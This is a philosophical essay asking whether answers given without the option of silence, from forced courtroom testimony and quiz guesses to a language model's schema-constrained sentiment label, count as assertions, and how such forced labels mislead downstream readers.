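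According to Robert Stalnaker, to assert something is to propose adding it to the common ground, the stock of assumptions that people in a conversation share. If nobody objects, later speakers can take the claim for granted. They have to accept it for the purposes of the conversation, but they don't have to believe it. Clara makes such a proposal to the court when she says "yes", whether or not she had a choice. The freedom that matters in this model is her hearers' freedom to reject what she says. But the model doesn't fully define assertion, because making a conjecture or an assumption can add to the common ground in the same way.

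Kent Bach and Robert Harnish define asserting *p* as expressing the belief that *p* and the intention that the hearer believe it too. To express a belief, in their sense, is to intend that the hearer take the utterance as a reason to think the speaker has it. A speaker can do this without having the belief, as liars do. If everyone in court knows that Clara had to answer, she can't expect them to take the mere fact that she spoke as a reason to think she believes what she said. They could still take her choice of "yes" over "no" as a reason, because the judge left that choice to her.

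Clara can no longer stay silent, but she can still choose what to say. Hawley's *Coercion and Lies* (2017) similarly distinguishes forcing a person to say *that* something is so from forcing them to say *whether* it is. The judge has forced Clara to say whether the light was green.

### What an answer conveys when nobody can opt out

Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) helps to explain why the freedom to say nothing makes answers more informative. Grice assumed that speakers normally cooperate, and he listed maxims that hearers expect them to follow, including giving as much information as the conversation requires and not saying anything without adequate evidence. Speakers can also opt out openly, for example by saying that their lips are sealed.

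If someone asks where John spends the summer and hears "Somewhere in Canada", they can infer that the speaker doesn't know where in Canada. A more exact answer would have been more helpful, so the speaker presumably lacked the evidence for one. If the answer has to be the name of a province, the listener can no longer make that inference, because "Ontario" might come from someone who knows or from someone who had to pick.

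A short formula shows how much a hearer loses. Suppose a share *k* of the people asked know the answer and always give it, and a share *g* of the others answer anyway. The probability that a person who answers knows is then

$$
\frac{k}{k + g(1-k)}
$$

If half the people know the answer, and one in ten of the others answers when they could decline, the probability that someone who answers knows is 91%. If nobody can decline, *g* is 1 and the probability falls to 50%, the same as before anyone answered. Answering is then no evidence that someone knows, although the content of the answer may still carry information, as the forced guesses of blindsight patients do.

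A hearer who doesn't know that the speaker had to answer will still make the usual inference and may be misled. Hawley describes a remedy from military and security work, where people agree in advance on a duress code, such as a set phrase or crossed fingers. A hostage can use the code to tell friends, without alerting the captors, that a statement isn't voluntary.

### Exam answers

In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle distinguishes real questions, where the speaker wants to know the answer, from exam questions, where the speaker wants to know whether the student knows it. Students can usually stay silent on an exam question by leaving it blank, if they are willing to lose the marks.

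There are good reasons to call an exam answer an assertion. The student writes an ordinary declarative sentence, and the examiner marks it right or wrong. In Searle's theory, an assertion commits the speaker to the truth of what she says, and a student who writes the wrong date for a treaty can't object to being held to her answer.

But Searle also counts an assertion as defective if it is obvious to both speaker and hearer that the hearer already knows what is being asserted, as it is in most exams. Bach and Harnish's definition fits exams poorly too, because the student can't be trying to convince the examiner of something the examiner already believes.

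A student may not believe the answer she gives in an exam. Jennifer Lackey describes a creationist teacher who tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, because she recognises that the evidence supports it. A creationist student could write the same sentence in a biology exam, and few people would call her a liar, because she would be showing that she had learned the material.

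These objections would all apply equally if the student could skip the question without losing marks, so the option of silence isn't enough to make an answer an ordinary assertion.

### Quiz-show guesses

A quiz show contestant has to choose one of four answers and can't pass. She has no idea which is right and says "B". Her answer is like an assertion in one respect, since the facts make it correct or incorrect. Michael Dummett even called assertion a kind of gamble that nobody will prove the speaker wrong.

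Mitchell Green identifies two more features of assertion that the contestant's answer lacks. A person who asserts something owes a strong justification if challenged, and is sincere only if they believe it. If the host asks, "How do you know?", the contestant can reply, "I don't, I guessed." That reply would undermine an assertion, but her guess still counts as her answer, and she wins the money if B is correct.

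A guess can still be good or bad by its own standards. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, explain these standards with the example of Latif, who is choosing between four law schools. Judging by past applicants, the chance that he will go to Yale is 38%, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20% and NYU 12%. "Yale" is a reasonable guess about where he will go, even though it is probably wrong. But if the question is "Will he go to Yale?", the natural guess is "No". A person can make opposite guesses on the same evidence because the two questions offer different alternatives.

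"Yale or Harvard" is also a reasonable guess, but "Yale, Stanford or NYU" isn't, even though it is slightly more likely to be true (70% against 68%). According to Dorst and Mandelkern, a guess that includes one possibility should include every more probable one. Quillien (2025), in *Experimenting With Guesses*, gives a similar example of a horse race in which Ajax has a 40% chance of winning, Benji 38%, Cody 18% and Ember 1%. "Cody or Ember" would be a terrible guess because it leaves out the two favourites.

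Dorst and Mandelkern explain these patterns as a compromise between being right and being informative. They give a guess the value

$$
P \times J^{\,r}
$$

where *P* is the probability that the guess is true and *r* is the share of the possible answers it rules out. *J* is a number, at least 1, that represents how much the guesser values being specific. The best guess about Latif depends on *J*:

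| Guess | Probability *P* | Share ruled out *r* | Best guess when *J* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four | 100% | 0 | below 1.67 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% | ¼ | 1.67 to 2.80 |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | ½ | 2.80 to 10.25 |
| Yale | 38% | ¾ | above 10.25 |

A cautious person can guess "one of the four", which takes no position beyond what they are sure of. A quiz that accepts only one school removes this option. Every permitted answer rules out three of the four schools, so *J* to the power of *r* is the same for all of them, and the best guess is the most probable school whether the guesser is cautious or bold. Dorst and Mandelkern regard "I don't want to guess", unlike "one of the four", as opting out rather than guessing.

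Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, argues that people can rationally think something to which they give an arbitrarily low probability, and that such thoughts are probably beliefs. This conflicts with the ordinary view that belief requires confidence, on which a person who guesses "Yale" at 38% doesn't believe that Latif will go there. Dorst and Mandelkern find Holguín's theory promising. If it is right, many guesses express beliefs, and Bach and Harnish would need something other than belief to separate guesses from assertions. The theory seems least plausible for ties. Dorst and Mandelkern allow a person to guess that a fair coin will land heads, but it would be odd to say that this person believes it will.

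### Forced options about belief

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), William James called a choice that nobody can avoid a "forced option". Accepting a truth or going without it is a forced option, because someone who suspends judgement also goes without it, whereas a person choosing whether to go out with or without an umbrella can stay at home. James argued that a person may let their "passional nature" decide what to believe if the option is forced, the stakes are high, both possibilities seem live to them and the evidence can't settle the question.

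The contestant's choice isn't forced in this way. The rules require her to name an answer, but she doesn't have to believe it. Clara has to answer too, but she can say "Yes" and still withhold judgement about the traffic light.

James pointed out that law courts have to decide on the best evidence available at the time. A judge can have good reason to rule for one side without being convinced that side is right, because the need for a decision is a reason to give one even though it isn't evidence for the ruling.

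### The threatened witness

Thomas Carson describes a witness who saw a crime and fears the defendant will harm him if he says so. The witness tells the court that he saw nothing, although everyone knows he saw the crime. Like Clara, he has to answer, but he also faces a threat that determines which answer he gives.

Carson argues that a person can lie without trying to deceive anyone, as long as they guarantee the truth of something they believe to be false. By this standard, a witness who testifies under oath that he saw nothing, even though everyone in court knows otherwise, is making an assertion and lying. In Stalnaker's model, his denial looks self-defeating because it contradicts what everyone already takes for granted. It might still make sense as an attempt to put something in the court's official record, which can differ from what the people in the room know.

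Philosophers who deny that a person forced to speak asserts anything often start from Dummett's example of persecutors who force a Christian to blaspheme. The persecutors know that he won't believe what he says. Kenyon (2010), in *Assertion and capitulation*, argues that such words only look like assertions and are really capitulations. He compares them with an actor's lines, which have a meaning but don't commit the actor to anything.

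Roy Sorensen argues that capitulations are assertions, because otherwise it would be hard to see why victims try so desperately to avoid them. Kenyon answers that people care about their pride, dignity and self-determination. Sorensen also observes that people make many ordinary assertions under some pressure.

Hawley supports Kenyon's conclusion with a comparison to gifts and promises. If Hawley hands over money because a neighbour threatens her, the money doesn't become the neighbour's, and she may take it back. Most philosophers agree that a promise made under threat usually doesn't bind either. Chwang argues in *On Coerced Promises* that such a promise gives the speaker no new moral reason to keep it, and that relying on it is less rational than relying on a free promise.

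According to Hawley, threats impair a person's authority to create obligations and permissions. Ordinary assertion depends on the same authority, because it makes speakers answerable for what they say and allows others to rely on it. Richard Moran, whom Hawley quotes, also sees taking responsibility for a claim as expressing one's freedom. Hawley concludes that a coerced statement is not a genuine assertion and therefore not a lie, even when the audience is innocent and unaware of the threat.

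This doesn't excuse everything a threatened person says. If the neighbour wants the money to have her ex-husband killed and threatens only to spray graffiti on Hawley's door, the payment still isn't a gift, but Hawley is wrong to make it. A false statement made under threat can be wrong for similar reasons, depending on how serious the threat is and whom the statement harms.

The comparison with promises works less well when nobody has wronged the speaker. David Owens, one of the philosophers Hawley draws on, holds that coercion invalidates a promise only if the coercion wrongs the person promising. A court may be entitled to threaten a witness with punishment for refusing to testify. If Owens's condition also applies to assertion, testimony under a lawful order can still be an assertion. That fits how courts treat testimony, since they compel it, rely on it and punish witnesses who lie.

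The court, perhaps legitimately, denies Carson's witness the option of silence, and the defendant threatens him if he tells the truth. The threat is the better reason to deny that he asserts anything. Clara faces only the requirement to answer, so the argument from coercion is weaker in her case, although ordering her to answer a question she can't answer may itself wrong her.

### Confessions under interrogation

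Rachel McKinney calls speech that someone is in some sense made to produce "extracted speech", and she is especially concerned with cases that wrong the speaker. Concept Cartography's glossary entry *extracted speech* gives the example of the Central Park Five, teenage boys who falsely confessed to attacking a woman jogging in New York and were wrongly convicted. Kassin (2025) reviews research that identifies interrogation tactics that can lead innocent people to confess.

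A false confession looks more like an assertion than a forced blasphemy does. The persecutors in Dummett's example don't care whether the Christian believes his words, but an interrogator usually wants the confession to be believable and may think it is true. Jurors hear it as the suspect's own account. If the suspect later retracts it, that also suggests it was an assertion.

On Hawley's view, a suspect's statement still isn't an assertion if a threat deprived the suspect of the authority to vouch for it. Seana Shiffrin's work on promises gives another reason to doubt that it is one. She distinguishes promises that a coercer scripts from those that a threatened person proposes, for example while negotiating, and argues that only the second kind can bind. A statement that repeats what the interrogator wants to hear is scripted in this sense, even if the interrogator never wrote it down.

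Extreme pressure can overwhelm a person's will completely. Hawley compares words produced this way to talking in one's sleep, which isn't intentional and so can't be an assertion. Such words may still be evidence, as bags under someone's eyes are evidence that they slept badly.

Confessions also show that a legal right to silence may mean little in practice. An exhausted teenager who thinks that confessing is the only way to go home won't see silence as a real option. The suspect may also have no real choice of answer, because the interrogator keeps asking until the suspect says yes.

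| Case | Free to stay silent | Free to choose the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exam answer | Yes, at the cost of the marks | Yes |
| Quiz-show guess without a pass | No | Yes, from the list |
| Clara's testimony | No | Yes, between yes and no |
| Carson's witness | No | No, because of the threat |
| Confession under pressure | Formally | Hardly |

### Responsibility without alternatives

Harry Frankfurt argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) that people can be responsible for what they couldn't have avoided. If so, losing the option of silence may not be enough to cancel responsibility for an answer. In his example, a man called Black wants Jones to do something and can make him do it, but will intervene only if he sees that Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones couldn't have done anything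 else, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

The example is easy to adapt to speech. Suppose Jones tells the police where he was last night because he thinks they ought to know, and Black would have made him tell them if he had been about to keep quiet. Jones could not have stayed silent, yet he seems to have made an ordinary assertion.

The main objection, which Robert Kane and David Widerker developed, concerns how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. He needs some earlier sign, such as a blush. If the sign guarantees the decision, something had already determined what Jones would do. Calling him responsible then assumes what the example is supposed to prove, since people who think responsibility is incompatible with determinism won't agree that he was. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones still had an alternative, which the example was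 meant to rule out. Frankfurt's defenders have constructed versions that don't rely on an earlier sign, but philosophers still disagree about whether these succeed.

The objection matters less for most forced answers. A judge who orders a witness to answer doesn't control or need to predict her decisions. The witness can still choose between answers for reasons that don't come from the order.

Frankfurt suggested instead that people are not responsible for something if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. This separates Clara from a witness who did see the light. Clara answers only because the judge won't let her decline, while the other witness would have said "Yes" anyway, so the judge's order plays no part in why she says it.

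Hawley imagines a harder case, in which a totalitarian state requires everyone to praise the landscape and many people do find it beautiful. She sets such cases aside because different theories of coercion may give different verdicts. On Frankfurt's principle, a citizen who would have praised the landscape anyway is responsible for praising it, and if assertion depends on responsibility, she can assert that it is beautiful. A visitor who hears only the praise can't tell whether the speaker finds the landscape beautiful or ugly.

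### How much silence matters on each account

The case for requiring the option of silence is strongest if asserting means freely taking responsibility for a claim, as Moran and Hawley hold. Even then, it might be enough that nobody has wronged the speaker or dictated the answer. Frankfurt's example also counts against strictly requiring the option, at least for those who accept it.

For Bach and Harnish, the option of silence matters mainly as evidence of sincerity. A hearer has better reason to attribute a belief to someone who could have declined to answer, and Grice's maxims explain why. Speakers without that option can still assert something, because they can intend their choice of answer to reveal a belief, but hearers have less reason to think they hold that belief.

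Stalnaker's account does not require the option of silence, because it depends on what a statement contributes to the conversation. Peirce's account doesn't require it either, though lacking the option might excuse the speaker. Williamson's definition requires it only if a rule has to be one that the speaker can follow. In practice, though, his rule makes the option important, because a person who doesn't know the answer can comply only by staying silent.

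Clara's "Yes" is probably best understood as a guess if the court knows she didn't see the light. If the jurors think she saw it, they will take her answer as testimony, and she can prevent that only if the judge lets her explain.

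## Whether a schema-bound selection by a language model is an assertion

Clara ordinarily makes assertions, so the only question about her "Yes" was whether the judge's order changed its status. With a language model, we first have to ask whether it asserts anything even when its output is unconstrained. If it never does, then `negative` on the ticket form isn't an assertion either, and adding an option to abstain wouldn't make it one.

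### Whether language models can assert anything

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. Chatbots trained to be accurate arguably have the function of informing people. They also seem to switch between speech acts, which is why users complain about a false statement in a factual answer but not in a short story they asked for. And when a user challenges them, chatbots often defend, explain or withdraw what they wrote, much as people do with their assertions.

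Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, accept some of this but require that a speaker's outputs have a descriptive function and that the agents it interacts with be able to sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. A model with further training for correctness may meet it but still can't be sanctioned. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, a sanction works only if hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users do notice which chatbots are reliable, and training on human feedback may make a model sensitive to such judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think current models have interests that a bad reputation could harm.

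They compare such a model to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It changes in response to criticism, but it would be strange to say that anyone had punished it or that it had ever asserted a temperature.

Williams and Bayne reply that a model with some of the features of an asserter is a borderline case. A toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" has a shaky grasp of other people's minds and little concern for her reputation, yet she is doing something close to asserting that she went to the zoo. They call this proto-assertion and think chatbots do it too. A thermometer doesn't qualify, because it can't explain its readings or use words for anything except reporting them. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that anything can be partly a promise or partly an assertion. The toddler is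 a good counterexample, though the label "proto-assertion" doesn't settle how far a hearer may rely on one.

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that models can't assert because they can't cooperate in Grice's sense, which requires acting with the hearer's conversational goal in mind. Almotahari calls this discursive respect, and holds that fairness requires people to return it. Someone who walks away while a friend is in mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation or an apology, but nothing is owed to a chatbot when a user closes the browser tab while it is still writing. Almotahari infers that the chatbot had no such respect for the user. It might still pass on knowledge, as a reliable clock does.

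The argument's weak step is that it infers what a model can do from what people owe it. Almotahari suggests that people owe chatbots no respect because rudeness can't harm them. If that is why, a model might be thoroughly disposed to give accurate and relevant answers and still be owed no respect. The argument also concerns a technical sense of "assertion". Almotahari accepts that very young children make assertions in the everyday sense, even if they aren't cooperative speakers.

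In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen (2026) draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl to argue that language models can't learn or understand causal relations. Tiehen holds that understanding other minds requires a causal theory of them, so models can't understand minds either. On this account, a speech act requires the speaker to intend that the hearer recognise what the speaker is trying to do, and a speaker with no understanding of minds can't form that intention. Models do fairly well on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, but Tiehen thinks they use a different mechanism from people. Williams and Bayne reply to arguments of this kind that such intentions may be too much to ask even of adults, who often seem to manage a conversation with much cruder ways of keeping track of each other.

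*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues, more radically, that the outputs don't mean anything, because literal meaning requires certain intentions that models can't plausibly have. This argument may not apply to an enum field, because a developer decides what `negative` stands for before the model runs, much as a green traffic light means "go" without having any intentions.

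In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili suggests that the dispute persists because the participants disagree about what asserting requires. On this view, a machine's utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, so models assert in one sense but not in another. That seems right about the debate, but anyone deciding how to treat a particular output still has to choose a conception.

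### The label under each account

Even if a model makes an assertion when it writes "The customer was unhappy" in free prose, applying these philosophers' accounts to `negative` on the ticket form extends their work, because they don't discuss forms without an abstention option.

Being only one word long doesn't prevent a label from being an assertion. The answer "Zoo!" is also one word, and the parent's question supplies the rest of its meaning, as the field name does for a label on the form.

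The label probably also has a descriptive function, because the company built the form to find out how customers feel and the model that fills it in learned to give correct answers. The label can't perform this function on the untranscribed ticket, but it can still have it, just as a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood.

The sanction requirement is harder to meet. People criticise speakers so that they will make better statements, or stay silent when they have no grounds for one. If the company marked the model down for entering `negative` on the untranscribed ticket and then retrained it, the model could only switch to `positive` or `mixed`, which have no more support. Criticism could improve its choices on tickets that contain some evidence, but no permitted answer on this ticket would deserve credit.

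The form also removes most of the behaviour that led Williams and Bayne to take chatbot assertion seriously. The output ends after the label, so it can't include a defence or an explanation. In prose, a model can distinguish a guess from a flat claim by adding "if I had to choose", but on the form both come out as `negative`. A cooperative speaker in Almotahari's sense would tell the company that the ticket has no transcript, which the form also prevents.

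Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, describes an assertion as creating a commitment to particular people. If Ana tells Ben that the bank is open on Sundays, she is responsible to Ben for the truth of what she said, and he can complain to her if it's false. This kind of commitment is also hard to find when a model selects a ticket label from a schema. The first reader of the label is a program, which can't complain, and the manager who sees the monthly chart never took part in an exchange with the model.

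The accounts that applied to Clara also differ on the label. On Williamson's account, the model breaks the knowledge rule whichever label it enters. On Bach and Harnish's, a reader who knows how the form works can't take the mere presence of an answer as a sign of belief, although the choice of `negative` over `positive` might be one. Stalnaker's account is the most favourable to counting the label as an assertion, because later reports presuppose the label just as later remarks in a conversation presuppose an accepted assertion. The label may even be more effective than Clara's testimony in this respect, since jurors could reject what she said but the charting software accepts every valid value.

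One can ask whether a system is entitled to give a definite answer without first settling whether it makes assertions. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) addresses entitlement on matters of public importance, such as whether a politician took bribes. It proposes that a system may affirm or deny a claim only if it can present grounds that outsiders can check and challenge. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined". In an invented corruption case, a payment counts as material if it was worth at least $500,000. The first records put its value between $300,000 and $800,000, so they don't establish whether it was material. Later records put it between $760,000 and $840,000, which establishes that part of the claim.

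Jülich then proves that a system can do without "Undetermined" and still have valid grounds for every yes or no answer only if there is a method for deciding every case. The system would itself be such a method, since anyone could run it on any case and read off the grounds. If no such method exists, a system that always answers must sometimes answer without grounds, treat a lack of proof as disproof, or exclude the difficult cases from its scope.

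The ticket form has three labels rather than two, and a support ticket matters much less than a corruption charge. But the form requires a sentiment label for every ticket, and no method can determine a caller's sentiment from a note that the call wasn't transcribed. The company could exclude such tickets, but if it keeps them and still requires a label, the label will have no basis.

### Discouraged, blocked and unused abstention

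Whether `negative` resembles an assertion also depends on how the model came to give an answer at all.

| Situation | Why there is an answer | Why the answer is `negative` |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt asks for one of three labels | The model followed the instruction | The model preferred it to the other labels |
| The decoder permits only three labels | The decoder blocked everything else | The model's relative probabilities, which masking can distort |
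| The list includes `unknown` | The model chose a sentiment over `unknown` | The model preferred it to the other labels |

A model given a schema in its prompt is in roughly Clara's position before she answers, since it can break the format as she could defy the judge and go to jail. In Usman's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the format when it lacked evidence, so a completed form from such a model suggests that it found some. That inference fails if the model always follows the format, or if a program rejects invalid outputs and reruns the model until it complies.

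Under constrained decoding, every run that ends must give an answer, so the presence of an answer is no evidence about the ticket. The model's probabilities still influence which label appears, but they don't always determine it. For example, when the model begins to write "not recorded", the decoder can force it to finish with `not satisfied`.

Reading the selection as an assertion is most plausible when the schema included `unknown` and the model chose `negative` anyway, because nothing outside the model required it to report a sentiment. Grice's maxims then also allow a reader to infer that the model had some basis for its choice.

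That inference is more reliable the more often the model enters `unknown` when it should. Suppose 80 of 100 tickets contain evidence of the customer's mood, and the model enters a sentiment for all 80. If it enters `unknown` for 18 of the other 20, it gives 82 sentiments, and 98% of them come from tickets with evidence. If it enters `unknown` for only 2 of the 20, it gives 98 sentiments, and 82% of them come from tickets with evidence, which is only slightly more than the 80% a reader would expect without the model's output.

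When a model never uses `unknown`, like the small ones Usman tested, the fact that it gave an answer is almost no evidence that it found something in the ticket. A model that abstains too readily gives fewer answers, but each answer is better evidence that it found something.

The prompt also needs to include abstention as an option. If the decoder permits `unknown` but the prompt lists only the three sentiments, the model is unlikely to produce it.

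### Would the model have given this answer anyway?

Frankfurt's principle about people who act only because they have no alternative suggests a test for individual answers. For the ticket form, the test is whether the model would have entered `negative` if it could have abstained. Neither Frankfurt nor the philosophers of AI assertion discussed here proposed this test.

Constrained decoding resembles Harry Frankfurt's story about Black, who will intervene only if Jones is about to decide the wrong way. If `negative` was already the most probable continuation before masking, greedy decoding would have selected it without the mask, just as Jones can decide the right way without Black's intervention. Black has to predict Jones's decision from a blush, whereas the software can read the model's original probabilities. Someone who thinks responsibility is incompatible with determinism will object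 that those probabilities already fixed the greedy choice, but that objection applies equally when the same model writes unconstrained prose.

With sampling, the feasible mass *Z* has a useful interpretation. Imagine that the software first picks a token without the mask, and picks again with the mask only if the first token was forbidden. The probability of ending up with a permitted label *y* is then

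$$
p(y) + (1-Z)\,\frac{p(y)}{Z} = \frac{p(y)}{Z}
$$

Ordinary masking gives *y* the same probability. *Z* is therefore the share of selections that would have needed no intervention. In the earlier example with single-token labels, *Z* was 6% for the ticket with no transcript and 60% for the one with a summary. The calculation can't show which stored labels belong to that share.

Feasible mass (*Z*) has the advantage of describing the original run, but it measures only how much the decoder interfered. If the prompt's list of labels or the model's reasoning has already ruled out abstaining, *Z* will be high and the test will classify a forced answer as free. The opposite error occurs when the blocked probability belongs to other spellings of the same label.

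Adding `unknown` to the form and running the ticket again is closer to Frankfurt's question, because it changes little except whether the model can abstain. If the company does this ten times and gets `unknown` every time, the original label was probably forced, although ten runs can't rule out that the model would give a sentiment about a quarter of the time. The result is less informative if the model never uses `unknown`, because every answer will pass the test. If the model overuses it, as Ling and colleagues found on logic problems, some answers will fail even though the model had good grounds for them. The company can find out which error to expect by trying the new form on tickets with and without transcripts.

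A prose rerun asks the model to describe the customer's mood in a sentence or two. This format gives the model the most ways to abstain or hedge, and its output is the kind that might count as an assertion. But it also changes the wording of the question, the length of the answer and the room for reasoning, and Röttger and colleagues saw models reverse their political answers after smaller changes. The model can also invent a mood in prose, just as it can in the form. If it writes that the customer "sounded frustrated" on a call nobody transcribed, the match with `negative` shows that it made the same error twice.

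The three methods have different weaknesses, so a company can trust a result more when all three agree. If the model writes in prose that it can't tell, enters `unknown` when the schema allows it, and gave the three labels little probability in the original run even after allowing for differences in spelling, it almost certainly produced a label only because the schema required one.

Passing the test is weaker evidence that a selection is an assertion than failing it is that the selection is not one. A model that always enters the first value on the list would pass if that value were `negative`, whatever the ticket contained. Frankfurt's principle is about why a person acted, but reruns show only whether the output would have been the same.

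### Guess, classification or measurement

If `negative` isn't an assertion, we could describe it in at least three other ways, which differ in what a reader may infer from the label.

On the guess reading, the label is the model's best answer to the question "Which of these three?" If the model's probabilities are reliable and the decoder picked the most probable complete label, a reader may infer that, given the ticket, `negative` is more likely than either of the other two labels, but not that the customer was probably unhappy. "Yale" was a good guess about Latif at 38%, and on a ticket with no transcript `negative` may lead by far less. If the decoder samples instead, the recorded label may not be the model's best guess.

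Jülich distinguishes between two kinds of entitlement. If a system can prove that one label scores higher than every other, it is entitled to a claim about its own computation, but a claim about the customer needs grounds from the customer's records.

On the classification reading, the model puts the ticket in a category so that other software can process it. An umpire's call settles how the game continues even if the umpire was wrong. Similarly, if the company sends all `negative` tickets to a senior member of staff, the label settles where this one goes. A reader may infer from the label how the company's systems will treat the ticket, but not how the customer felt. This reading suits routing well but suits the sentiment chart badly, because the chart is meant to show how customers felt, not how the software sorted their tickets.

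The measurement reading treats the model as an instrument. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, contrasts a fuel gauge, which tracks the world physically, with language, which represents things through the people who use it. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, links the study of chatbots to the epistemology of scientific instruments and treats conversation with them as make-believe. Williams and Bayne object that this puts chatbots too close to calculators. This objection is weaker for the ticket form, which removes the explanations, retractions and changes of mode that distinguish a chatbot from a calculator.

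A reader can trust an instrument as far as someone has tested it. Suppose the company compares the model's labels with what customers later said, and finds that 90% are right for tickets with transcripts and 60% for tickets without. If a fifth of tickets lack a transcript, 84% of labels are right overall, but anyone who applies that figure to the untranscribed ticket will trust its label too much. Some instruments also need a way to indicate a fault. A fuel gauge with a disconnected sensor may point to "empty", just as it would for an empty tank. Similarly, a sentiment form without `unknown` produces an ordinary label even when the transcript is missing.

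| Reading | What `negative` permits a reader to infer | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The customer was unhappy, if the source is trustworthy | That the model could abstain and does so when it should |
| Guess | `negative` was more probable than the other labels | The list of labels and how the decoder picked one |
| Classification | How the company's systems will treat the ticket | The rules attached to each category |
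| Measurement | The customer was unhappy with a tested probability | The accuracy on tickets of the same kind |

"Measurement" seems the best description of the model's selection for the untranscribed ticket under constrained decoding. That description doesn't depend on whether the model has beliefs or intentions, and the company can check it. "Guess" is also reasonable for anyone who accepts that the model was trying to answer correctly. A company that presents the label as a finding is responsible for that claim, whatever the model was doing when it selected the label.

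### When the database keeps only the answer

All four readings depend on facts that the company's database may not contain, such as the list of labels and whether the ticket had a transcript. The program saves only the word `negative`, an analyst counts the entries, and the chart shows a percentage of unhappy customers. A forced selection can become a statement about customers in this way without anyone lying or making a technical mistake.

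According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peirce and Gottlob Frege both separated the content of a statement from what a speaker does with it. A speaker can affirm a proposition, doubt it, ask whether it is true, or merely express it. Someone who says "If it is raining, the match is off" has not asserted that it is raining. A forced label is also like part of a conditional, "If one of these three words has to go here, it is `negative`." The database stores only the label, without the condition, so a reader will usually take it as affirmed.

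Suppose the company processes 1,000 tickets a month, of which 700 have transcripts. The model enters `negative` for 210 of those and for all 300 tickets without a transcript, so the chart shows 51% unhappy customers. The next month, a developer adds `unknown` to the form and nothing else changes. The model now enters `unknown` for the 300 tickets without a transcript, and the chart falls to 21%. A manager who doesn't know about the new option might think that customers had become happier, but the figure among tickets with transcripts was 30% in both months.

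The error can also spread to systems that are free to abstain. A second model might read the database to summarize the customer's account and write, "The customer was unhappy after the call in March." The second model could have left this sentence out, and it has a company record to support it. If free prose can be an assertion, the second model asserts what the first only selected from a list. Someone who asks for evidence will get the stored label and may not think to ask how it was produced.

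The harm can be more serious when an answer affects how someone is treated. Suppose a clinic uses a model to fill in a form from referral letters, and the form has a required boolean called `penicillin_allergy`. One letter doesn't mention allergies, so the model enters `false`. A doctor who later reads "Penicillin allergy: no" may assume that somebody asked the patient. Jülich warns against treating missing proof as disproof in this way, and the doctor would have no reason to suspect it from the record.

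Jülich's proposed certificates would keep the information that such records lose. Each one states the claim, its grounds, assumptions, scope and date, and where the evidence came from. In the corruption case, a citizen who accepts the evidence can still ask who set the threshold at $500,000, and why. A support ticket needs less detail. If the company stored the field's description, the permitted values and whether there was a transcript, a manager could ask why the chart counted 300 customers as unhappy when nobody had recorded what they said.
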